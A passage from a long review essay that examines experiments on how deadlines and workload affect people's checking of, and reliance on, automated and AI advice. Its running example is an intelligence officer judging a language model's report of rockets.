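Participants knew how accurate the system was, but they may not have known how inaccurate they were. Without advice, they were right on about 65% of pairs. At these accuracy levels, the system is right in about nine out of ten disagreements, yet participants deferred to it in only half of them. A longer deadline barely changed this, and their final accuracy was only about two percentage points higher with ten seconds than with two.

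Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a statistical formula that combined the separate judgments of people and algorithms did much better than either alone. The people's judgments must therefore have contained information that the algorithms lacked. But people are bad at weighing their own view against the machine's. Many of their errors are under-reliance, so training that taught only suspicion would make these errors worse.

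These studies do not show that armed forces should take the officer out of the decision. The participants had no special training and judged the same kind of picture as the aid, whereas the officer may have information the aid lacks, such as the usual traffic on that road. A percentage score also doesn't reflect the difference in harm between falsely reporting rockets and missing them.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

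If hurried people weigh advice badly, it might help to show them how the aid reached it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a model of this transparency with three levels. At the first, the display shows the aid's goals and the action it proposes. The second adds the reasoning behind the advice, and the third adds what is likely to happen if the person follows it and how uncertain that is. The officer's recommendation, "rockets" with a short summary of reasons, would be roughly at the second level.

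Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested the idea with a task close to a military one. Participants had to assign the best uninhabited vehicle, such as a drone, to each mission. An aid recommended a vehicle, and they had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject its advice. The researchers measured how accurately participants used the aid, meaning how often they accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

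The shorter deadline lowered accuracy and made the work feel more demanding. Greater transparency about the aid's reasoning raised accuracy, including for hurried participants, and made people trust the aid more and find it easier to use. But it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information.

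This is plausible, because the model's reasons take time to read. In three minutes, the officer can study the model's summary of its reasons or open the source reports, but she may not have time for both. If the summary describes long tubes under a tarpaulin in the drone images, she can check that only by looking at the images.

Transparency has had mixed results in calmer conditions as well. In a similar vehicle-management task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong and make correct decisions faster. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports that greater transparency typically improves accuracy but can also bias people towards agreeing with the advice. An explanation can persuade someone who has no time to test it, which would make things worse for an officer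 who already tends to accept advice.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, also report that participants in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment who had 12 seconds detected fewer of the aid's errors than those who had 25. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments of overreliance as defined here. The remedy depends on whether the hurried participants demanded stronger evidence before they rejected advice or simply had less evidence. Instructors can try to change how much evidence trainees demand, but training cannot give them more time.

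### Agreement and discrimination

Some of these experimenters counted how often people used the aid or agreed with it. Others measured discrimination. In the luggage and medical search tasks, this meant telling pictures with a target from those without, but in the vehicle task it meant telling right advice from wrong. Reliance training is concerned with telling right advice from wrong, which few of these studies measured.

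| Study | What the experimenters measured | Effect of a shorter deadline | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | dependence on the aid | rose | agreement |
| Boussemart and colleagues | requests for the computer's plan | odds doubled | use of the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | performance in finding threats | fell if advice came first; held steady if it came after | performance of person and aid together |
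| Rieger and colleagues | telling bags with weapons from bags without | fell with and without the aid | discrimination of targets |
| Rieger and Manzey, medical search | telling images with targets from images without | fell without the aid, held steady with it | discrimination of targets |
| Hua and colleagues | changes to the first answer | rose from 14.8% to 17.7% | agreement, nearly always |
| Hua and colleagues | accuracy when the system was wrong | no detectable extra loss from the advice | discrimination of advice, on two errors per deadline |
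| Tatasciore and Loft | correct acceptance and rejection | fell | discrimination of advice |

The rows on agreement fit the popular view that people in a hurry do what the machine says. They cannot show whether people accepted more bad advice, because people who become less sure of themselves will agree more often with an aid that is right nine times in ten. Combined performance can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a drop in checking. In the medical search task, it held steady while participants checked less, because the aid was accurate enough to make up for it.

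Only two rows directly address bad advice, and their results differ. The face-matching result is weak evidence of no effect because it rests on so few errors. The vehicle result is firmer, but it comes from one laboratory task with two time limits. It supports the view that deadlines of this length make people less able to catch a wrong recommendation. It can't show what happens when an officer has three minutes instead of ten.

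### Belgian cadets and a simulated drone strike

Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, whose average age was 26. Each played a drone operator who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right, because the enemies were present and no civilians or infrastructure were at risk. In others an attack was clearly wrong. In the rest, called "moral" scenarios, an attack would remove a threat to allied troops but might harm civilians or infrastructure.

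Participants had 15 seconds for some decisions and 4 seconds for others. In part of the experiment, an AI system gave them a recommendation after they read the scenario and before they decided. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

The researchers expected that hurried participants would rely more on the AI and that this would change their decisions. The only effect they report on the share of attacks came from the type of scenario, not from the deadline, the AI's advice or the two together. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clear cases for attack, 1.8% of the clear cases against and 60.3% of the moral ones.

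Felt responsibility did change. The average rating was lower with the AI (69.1) than without it (75.2), and lower with four seconds to decide (70.8) than with 15 (73.3), a drop that was clearest in the moral scenarios. These are small shifts on a 200-point scale. Because people gave the rating after seeing the picture of the outcome, it may also reflect whether the decision had turned out well.

Salatino and colleagues write that the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure support the hypothesis that such pressure may lead to overreliance. That does not follow, because a lack of time to think can make a person feel less responsible even for a decision she made entirely by herself. Feeling responsible, like trust, is an attitude and not a measure of reliance. The paper does not state how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed it when it was.

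The share of attacks doesn't show how often participants followed the AI. Suppose that, in 100 moral scenarios, the AI recommends an attack in 50 and restraint in the other 50. With 15 seconds to decide, participants attack in 35 of the scenarios where the AI recommends it and in 25 of those where it recommends restraint. With four seconds, they attack in 40 and 20. They launch 60 attacks either way, but the number of recommendations they follow rises from 60 to 70. In the clear scenarios, the share of attacks had hardly any room to change, because participants almost always attacked in one kind and almost never in the other.

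The sample was also smaller than it looks. The reported statistics imply that about 28 people were in the analysis of attacks and 34 in the analysis of responsibility, and the paper does not explain the gap. Four seconds is little time to read a scenario and then a recommendation, and the program moved on when a participant did not answer. If the slowest participants missed many of the short trials, their remaining decisions may come mostly from cases they found easy.

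The experiment shows that soldiers felt slightly less responsible when they were hurried and when they had an AI's advice, but it does not show whether they followed that advice more often when hurried. If the program stored each recommendation beside the participant's answer, the researchers could still count how often hurried cadets followed wrong advice.

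## Do short deadlines do the same to advice from AI models?

They do when people see the advice before forming their own view. The effect is smaller and less certain when people have to answer first. Most experiments with AI advice report how often hurried people followed wrong advice, a figure missing from the Belgian drone study. Unlike a red or green signal on an X-ray, the advice usually comes with reasons, which take time to read. The "AI" in these experiments ranges from recommendations that the researchers fixed in advance to a language model that answered questions about seven documents.

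### Advice on logic puzzles

In the most detailed test, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to solve logic puzzles by prescribing medicine for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Each alien had two correct medicines, but one was better because it fitted more symptoms. The researchers had the AI recommend the best medicine for about 60% of the aliens, the second-best for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, each time with a short reason.

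Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of advice before, advice after and no advice, and a smaller group never got advice. In the hurried conditions, one clock counted down the whole session and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could still answer late.

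Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their final answer. In one version of the experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the clocks. In the other, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and each person had the clocks either throughout or not at all.

| When the advice appeared | 159 people, no clocks | 159 people, clocks | 316 people, no clocks | 316 people, clocks |
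|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| after a first answer | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| random mix | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

In the larger experiment, overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). In the smaller one, overreliance rose by five points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

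The average score fell only from 77% to 74% despite the extra overreliance. Bad recommendations appeared on 40% of puzzles, and hurried participants copied them 18 percentage points more often, which adds about seven bad answers per 100 puzzles. The score fell by less than that partly because the second-best medicine earned half marks. Hurried participants may also have accepted more of the good advice, or copied bad answers on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway. Swaroop and colleagues did not report how often people rejected good advice, so it is unclear from their averages how much each of these contributed.

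Time pressure lowered scores far more among participants who had no advice, from 66% to 51%. Even when hurried, those with advice scored above the 70% that the AI would have scored alone. That is better than most people did with an aid in the luggage and face-matching experiments. Participants could easily check the AI's advice on these puzzles, because everything they needed was on the screen and they could test the AI's reason against a rule or two.

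Such a test would expose a wrong medicine but not a second-best one, since the reason given for a second-best medicine was true. The overreliance figures therefore include people who checked but stopped too soon, as well as people who never checked. The intelligence officer could make the same mistake if she confirms that a patrol report mentions long crates, as the model's summary says, but misses that "food" fits more of the five sources.

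### After the clock has gone

Swaroop and colleagues ran the 316-person experiment because the clocks had a lingering effect in the 159-person one. Participants who worked an unhurried shift and then one under the clocks answered much faster in their next unhurried shift than in their first, and their results resembled those of the hurried shifts. The researchers suggest that people learned to do the task quickly and kept doing so, even when it made them less accurate.

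The two experiments together give some reason to doubt that people sped up because of practice. Participants in both worked for 20 minutes in total. With advice shown alongside the puzzle, people who never saw a clock took an average of 76 seconds per alien, while people who alternated between shifts with and without a clock took 48 seconds in the shifts without one. The other groups, including people who had no advice, showed the same pattern. Overreliance was also higher in the clock-free shifts (51%) than among people who never saw a clock (41%). These comparisons are between separate experiments with different participants, and the short shifts may have hurried people by themselves, so the results support a lasting effect without proving it.

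Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less. When the first shift had clocks, a participant's half in that shift predicted their half over the remaining three shifts. There was no such link when the first shift had no clocks, which may mean that participants changed how they worked once they faced them. But a five-minute shift held only about half a dozen puzzles, so two or so bad recommendations may have decided which half a participant fell into.

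If the effect is real, it matters for training, because an officer who learns on a busy Monday to forward the model's answer may still do so on a quiet Thursday, when she has time to read all five reports. The experiment didn't test whether the habit lasts for days, though, because only a break screen separated its shifts. The effect would also mean that experiments that hurry the same people in some trials and not in others may underestimate the effect of a deadline, because the hurried way of working carries over into the calm trials. Two of the other main experiments on AI advice have this design.

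### A 30-second limit and a threat to pay

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 24 reviews, answering alone first and then again after seeing the AI's verdict. For eight of the reviews, a correct answer earned 50 cents. For another eight, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. For the remaining eight, participants earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw only the verdict, another saw it with the words that influenced it highlighted, and a third saw it with a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

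Haduong and Smith calculated RAIR, which measures how often people switch to correct advice, and RSR, which measures how often they hold firm against wrong advice. Both ratios fell under the time limit in the groups with highlighted words or a ChatGPT explanation, but the fall was statistically significant only in the ChatGPT group. Without the extra time pressure, the ChatGPT explanations had raised both ratios, and the time limit cancelled that gain.

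The researchers gave ChatGPT a review and a label, and asked it to explain in fewer than 50 words why the label was right, whether or not it was. The explanations therefore had nothing to do with how the AI reached its verdict. They still helped some readers, perhaps because a case for a false label is a little less convincing than a case for a true one, and readers need time to notice the difference.

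Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant said, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But if people had simply accepted more advice, RAIR would have risen. Instead, both ratios fell, which looks more like the rushed check in the earlier model than like deference to the AI. An analysis of all three groups linked pressure to lower RSR but found no clear direction for RAIR, so the drop in resistance to wrong advice is better supported than the drop in RAIR.

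The time limit was not tight. People took about 20 seconds with a 30-second limit and about 30 seconds with no limit. Much of the damage may therefore have come from seeing the clock run. An officer with three minutes might similarly answer in two, a habit that instructors could try to correct.

The threat of losing money slowed participants down instead. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's report elsewhere of about 30 seconds per review both with and without the threat. Accuracy hardly changed in any group despite the extra time. RSR fell by 8% among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, but for those who saw highlighted words, the threat raised RAIR without lowering RSR.

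Higher stakes may help more when people have evidence they can check. People judging these reviews alone are right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so participants who took more care had little useful evidence to examine. By contrast, an officer who hears that an air strike will follow her answer can open the drone images.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real advice. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews by design, although the underlying program is right on 86% of reviews of this kind. With only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing at random, so the experiment measures how people treat advice but not whether they would gain by following more of it. Participants also couldn't learn how often the AI was wrong, because they received no feedback after two practice reviews.

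The ratios are also based on very few cases. In eight reviews the AI was right four times and wrong four times, and participants' first answers were right about half the time, so each person's RAIR and RSR under each kind of pressure came from about two reviews each. The accuracy figures are doubtful too, because the table gives identical numbers for all three groups, while according to the text the ChatGPT group was significantly more accurate.

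### Pathologists with ten seconds

In one experiment with trained experts, 28 people who work with tissue samples estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. All but three were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same answers for a different bias.

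The experts judged 20 images without help and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an estimate from a real image-recognition program. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the weight each expert gave to the advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). If an expert's unaided estimate is 40% and the program's is 60%, a final answer of 50% scores 0.5. The average weight was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The researchers compared each expert with herself, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

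Some of the increase from 0.49 to 0.55 may reflect less consistent estimates rather than more reliance on the program. The formula divides the distance an expert moved from her first estimate by that distance plus the remaining gap between her final estimate and the program's. It ignores direction, so an expert who started at 40%, saw the program's 60% and answered 20% would score 0.33, although she had moved away from the advice. Anything that makes people's estimates less consistent will therefore raise the score, and time pressure probably does make them less consistent. Without the program, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown.

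Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave up a right answer for the program's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a common genetic test. The wrong answers that experts switched to were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers interpreted the larger errors as more severe automation bias, but they did not test the difference, and it rests on 19 cases in each condition.

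Over the whole experiment, the program led experts to correct 29 wrong answers and abandon 38 right ones. It still reduced their average error, because it slightly improved their estimates on many images without moving them across the threshold between yes and no. For a commander who acts on a yes-or-no answer, the changed answers matter more than the average error. Likewise, an officer's summary can change from "food" to "rockets" even as most of its details become more accurate.

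### Answering before seeing the advice

The alien puzzles give some support to a checking routine that starts with a written judgment. Under time pressure, people who answered before they saw the advice overrelied on 44% of bad recommendations, compared with 59% for people who saw it with the puzzle, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy was about the same, at 76% and 74%. Answering first was slower, at 55 seconds per alien instead of 41, which works out to about 22 decisions in 20 minutes instead of 29. The slower pace would matter to a unit that must clear a queue, and the lower overreliance would matter to one that acts on a single false report of rockets.

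Answering before seeing the advice may help the people who overrely on it most. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the half of hurried participants who overrelied most. On hard puzzles, these participants scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after their own answer. The other half did about as well either way and worked faster when the advice came at once. The numbers were small because the comparison used only the group who had a mix of advice. Ten minutes of watching people work identified the overreliers much better than personality questionnaires, which were unreliable.

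Stress theory predicted that hurried people would stick to their first judgment and so reject good advice. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues, giving people less time to reconsider after seeing the AI's advice usually made them rely on it less. Giving them less time to look at the problem before their first answer had no consistent effect on their reliance. A routine that gives the officer two and a half minutes on her own and then 20 seconds for the model's answer might therefore replace overreliance with under-reliance.

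A master's thesis, *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), suggests another way that timing matters. In its experiment, 74 people received advice about patterns that looked like QR codes. The advice came from an AI or a human expert and was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Van Rossum analysed their decisions with a model in which evidence builds up towards one of two answers. Advice mainly moved the starting point, so people began closer to one answer before weighing any evidence.

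With enough time, participants leaned against the AI when its advice was poor. The deadline reduced that resistance, but the thesis found no increase in leaning towards good AI advice, the effect of most interest to a commander. The loss of resistance was not clearly harmful either. If the task had two possible answers, as in the model, advice that was right 60% of the time was still better than guessing, and people who leaned against it were making a mistake. One small thesis is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat all scepticism as good judgment.

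A written judgment also gives no protection when the officer and the model make the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues found that when the pathologists' own estimates were wrong, they gave the program's advice more weight if it was close to their error, and reported more confidence afterwards. The link between closeness and acceptance was somewhat weaker under the countdown, with a coefficient of 0.56 compared with 0.65 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure may reduce this kind of false confirmation, perhaps because hurried people accept advice whether or not they agree with it, but they did not test whether the two coefficients differ.

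### Seven documents in ten minutes

The officer's task seems more like the one in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) than like a puzzle. In that experiment, 393 people acted as city councillors and decided whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an official brochure on the chemical. Some were irrelevant or untrustworthy. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision.

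A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer questions about the documents. It was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
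|---|---|---|
| first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Zhi and colleagues report that access to the chatbot from the start helped hurried people and harmed those with enough time. The averages fit this pattern, and a statistical test gave clear evidence that the effect of access depended on the time available. Comparisons between individual groups give weaker support. At ten minutes, people with the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly.

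The firmer finding is that extra time helped people less if they had the chatbot throughout. An additional 20 minutes raised their scores by only 1.2 points, compared with about three points for people who had no chatbot and nearly four for people who got it late. People who had it throughout also opened hardly any more of the documents while writing when they had 30 minutes than when they had ten. Given 30 minutes, they remembered the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three among people who had no chatbot, and correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer sources (34% compared with 44%). A commander who extends the deadline may therefore get little more checking if the model's answer is already on the screen.

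In this experiment, a judgment-first routine also worked poorly when time was very short. People who got the chatbot late in the ten-minute version had it for about the last three minutes. They wrote the worst essays of any group, and many said they couldn't make good use of the chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who got it late wrote less one-sided essays than those who had no chatbot, with about as many arguments. Some asked the chatbot for the case against their decision and added it to their essays.

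The essay score does not measure whether people accepted wrong advice. The chatbot answered from the documents, and the researchers found no case in their testing where it misrepresented one. Participants were therefore using a tool that was nearly always accurate, and relying on such a tool when hurried is sensible.

In another experiment, which did not vary the deadline, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*) put false information into a language model's answers while 77 people, most of them students, solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who let more errors through tended to skip careful reading of the task, copy whole blocks of text and return repeatedly to the model's answers. Some hesitated over a false answer, asked the model a follow-up question and then accepted the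 answer. An officer who asks the model whether it is sure uses some of her three minutes without checking anything.

### Trained staff, long documents and daily use

None of these experiments put trained people under a deadline with long documents and advice that was sometimes wrong. The pathologists were experts, but they estimated a percentage from a single picture. The people who worked through seven documents were members of the public with no stake in the town's water. An analyst who has read patrol reports for years knows which units exaggerate and which roads carry food. That knowledge could make her three-minute check much better than a stranger's, but it could also make her more confident in rejecting the model's advice when it is right.

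Repeated use is a larger gap in the evidence. People in the deadline experiments worked with the AI for at most half an hour at a time, but the officer may use the model every day for months. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied a series of personal finance decisions without varying the time available. People who rated themselves as experts accepted less of the AI's advice as the series went on, although the advice was always sound and nobody told them whether they had been right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing every recommendation against one's own view. The decline was slower when the AI advised on only some of the decisions.

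This runs against the common worry that long experience with a reliable system makes people careless. An experienced officer might tire of arguing with the model and ignore it, or tire of checking it and obey. Deadlines could push her further in either direction. Giving advice only some of the time is not a safe solution either. In the puzzle experiment without time limits, people who received advice on only some of the aliens copied more of the puzzle's bad recommendations than people who always received it. With time limits, that difference disappeared.

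The deadlines were artificial. Each puzzle, hotel review and tissue image had its own countdown, with a mild penalty or none for running over. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists rarely face a countdown for each slide. They hurry because of the number of specimens waiting, as the officer would if 20 more truck columns were in her queue.

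## Does heavy workload reduce checking?

A queue of 20 truck columns adds to the officer's workload even if nobody sets a deadline. This multi-task load differs from task difficulty, which is how hard one judgment would be if she had nothing else to do. Blurred drone images make the truck question harder, whereas having to follow a radio while reading clear images adds load.

A difficult judgment makes the officer worse at catching the model's mistakes, so accepting more of its advice may be sensible. An extra task doesn't necessarily make her worse at catching them, but each check then takes time and attention away from that task. Experiments show that extra tasks can keep people from noticing automation failures. There is much less evidence that they make people accept wrong recommendations, and a large prescribing experiment found no effect of interruptions or longer cases.

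### Watching an automated monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Over four 30-minute sessions, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant at a low or high level, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

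After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability switched. The missed failures are omission errors. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

The single-task result suggests that complacency comes from how people divide their attention, not from laziness. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, one of the Berlin researchers behind the luggage-screening experiments, built a general account of complacency and automation bias on this idea. In their account, manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and people attend less to the automated task because it seems to need no supervision.

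Moving attention in this way can be reasonable, because someone who looks at the gauges every few seconds will let her tracking slip. To call an operator complacent for looking less often, a researcher would need to know how often she should have looked. That depends on how often the routine fails and how serious a missed failure is compared with poor tracking. If complacency takes about 20 minutes to show, a ten-minute classroom exercise would end before an instructor could see it.

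### Difficulty without a second task

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that studies often find people rely on aids more when a task is difficult, but that the results conflict on whether this helps them. In one study they cite, people searching pictures used an aid more when the experimenters labelled the task difficult, whether or not it was.

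In their own experiment, 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with no other task to do. In some sessions an aid made suggestions that were right either 82% or 50% of the time, and in others there was no aid. Correct suggestions did not generally make decisions more efficient, on a measure based on response times, though the aid helped more with the difficult shapes.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid gave a wrong suggestion on a difficult shape. They took this as a sign that the students were not engaged. Strong overreliance would produce the same errors, so the exclusion may have removed the students of most interest to an instructor.

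### Interrupted prescribers

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested how interruptions and more complex cases affected 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. In every case, one drug on the list was unsafe for that patient. The system gave correct alerts in three cases and no alerts in another three. In the remaining three, it missed the unsafe drug and raised a false alert about a safe one.

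Short cases contained six pieces of information, including three drugs, and long ones contained 17, including eight drugs. In some short cases, the system interrupted students while they were reading drug information. They had to find three facts and remember them to calculate a dose before they could go on.

| Type of case | Missed the unsafe drug, no alerts | Missed the unsafe drug, wrong alerts | Dropped a safe drug, wrong alerts |
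|---|---|---|---|
| short | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| short, with an interruption | 55% | 79% | 60% |
| long | 48% | 75% | 64% |

Correct alerts cut the share of missed drugs to about 8%. Wrong alerts did a lot of harm, although the researchers had warned students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and told them to always double-check. When the alerts were wrong, neither interruptions nor longer cases made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Interrupted students obeyed false alerts a little less often, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). Magrabi, Li and colleagues (2010) also detected no effect of interruptions in an earlier experiment, reported in *Errors and electronic prescribing*.

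These null results are better evidence about brief interruptions than about heavy workload. Students had plenty of time, and their half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so they could see where they had stopped. The longer cases may not have been much harder, because students without alerts missed about as many unsafe drugs in long cases as in short ones. Lyell and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which more demanding displays made people worse at monitoring. The easier displays were gauges with marked danger zones, and the harder ones were raw numbers whose limits people had to remember.

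The design also interrupted students only when they looked something up. That analysis excluded students who never triggered the interruption, 36 of the 120 in the cases without alerts but only four in the cases with wrong alerts. Nearly every student who received wrong alerts in the interrupted case had therefore opened the drug reference at least once, and 60% of them still dropped the safe drug. Some may have looked up a different drug. Others may have read the right entry without taking it in, which Lyell and colleagues say earlier studies have also found. Counting the source reports an officer opens would not detect this failure.

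In a later analysis of the same experiment, the researchers found that students who missed unsafe drugs had a lower mental load than students who did not. This may be because checking itself adds to the load, since reading the drug reference is more work than waiting for an alert. Comparing how busy people feel with how many mistakes they make therefore can't show whether workload causes the mistakes. To test that, experimenters have to impose the workload themselves.

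### Suspect advice in a simulated air battle

For the master's thesis *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) recruited 40 Air Force graduate students and officer cadets to play weapons directors, who guide fighters from an AWACS surveillance aircraft. Participants could direct each aircraft by hand or accept the system's recommendations, one at a time or all at once. Half had about two and a half times the load of the others, with more friendly and enemy aircraft.

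Before the battle, half the participants read that an enemy attack on the software had made the recommendations about 15% less effective and reliable. The table shows the share of recommendations that each group of ten accepted and its average trust in the system afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Briefing | Load | Recommendations accepted | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| system working normally | light | 82% | 4.7 |
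| system working normally | heavy | 84% | 4.9 |
| system attacked | light | 42% | 3.5 |
| system attacked | heavy | 62% | 3.4 |

The warning lowered trust about equally under light and heavy load, but among people who had read it, the acceptance rate for recommendations was 20 percentage points higher under heavy load. A trust questionnaire would not have shown this difference.

Daly concluded that load matters more when people distrust a system. Load raised acceptance by 20 points among people who had read the warning and by two points among the others. His figures imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 18 (p ≈ 0.055), just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The groups were also so small that one person could noticeably change the average. One person in the group with the warning and a light load accepted nothing, and without that person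 the group's average would be 46%.

The attack in Daly's study was only a story. The computers were not powerful enough to alter the recommendations during the battle, so the advice was no worse for people who had read about the attack. Participants with a heavy load may therefore have rejected good advice less often than those with a light load, although the result is often read as a warning about overreliance. A rejected recommendation also doesn't show that someone checked it, because a player who sent a fighter by hand to the target the system had suggested would still count as not using the advice.

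The extra work of overriding the system probably explains much of the difference. Directing one aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning, while a single menu item accepted every recommendation on the screen. With two and a half times the load, doing everything by hand may no longer have been possible.

Trust in an automated tool can fall as workload rises, as it did in *Differences in Trust Between Human and Automated Decision Aids*. In the study, 126 people had to choose the safest route for a military convoy after the tool and a person gave them conflicting information.

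### Army aviators with four tasks

More recent evidence comes from trained soldiers using conventional automation rather than a language model. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. The aviators had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation that was about 70% or 90% reliable, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance on a task slipped.

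Aviators who felt busier followed more prompts. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But prompts appeared when performance was slipping, and a struggling aviator has good reason both to report a high workload and to take the help. The workload programmed into the task had no detectable effect on how much the aviators used the automation. This was a weak test, because both versions of the task mixed easy and hard periods, in different orders, with average difficulty settings of 6.0 and 7.2.

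Reliability made no detectable difference either, so the aviators used the 70% system about as much as the 90% one. Each trial lasted only five minutes, which may have been too short to tell the systems apart. Using automation raised their scores but did not make the work feel lighter. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators went on monitoring the automation, which would mean that busy experts kept checking. The researchers also recorded eye movements, which could show whether the aviators monitored the automation, but did not include them in this analysis.

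### Workload in a headquarters

Interruptions in a headquarters are longer and leave fewer reminders than those in the prescribing experiments. If the commander calls the officer to a briefing while she is halfway through the patrol report, she may come back to a screen that shows "rockets" but not which reports she had read. A checklist that records each report as she finishes it might remind her where she stopped, as the half-finished orders did for the students, though the prescribing experiments did not test a screen without such cues.

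She also faces many recommendations at once, and a button that accepts them all would make checking very easy to skip. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated. If she accepts 20 recommendations with one click, she should expect two to be wrong, and there is only about a 12% chance that all 20 are right, even though each one is likely to be right on its own.

A long spell of heavy work might also stop an operator from noticing that the model has become less reliable, as McGuire and Bernkopf feared stress would. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well an aid performs and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. This is conjecture, because the study's participants had only one task, classifying vessels.

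Workload may matter again if the system fails outright and she has to read all five reports without it. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants with heavier workloads were less accurate when they took over from a highly automated system. An earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues did not find this.

Finally, the participants in these experiments decided alone, while several people in a headquarters may see the same recommendation. Suppose, for illustration, that a rushed analyst working alone catches 30% of wrong recommendations. Two who check independently and just as carefully would catch 51%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 15%, together they would catch about 28%, slightly fewer than the analyst working alone. The gain from a second analyst would also be smaller if the same reports misled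 both.

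## Does sleep loss make people less careful with automated advice?

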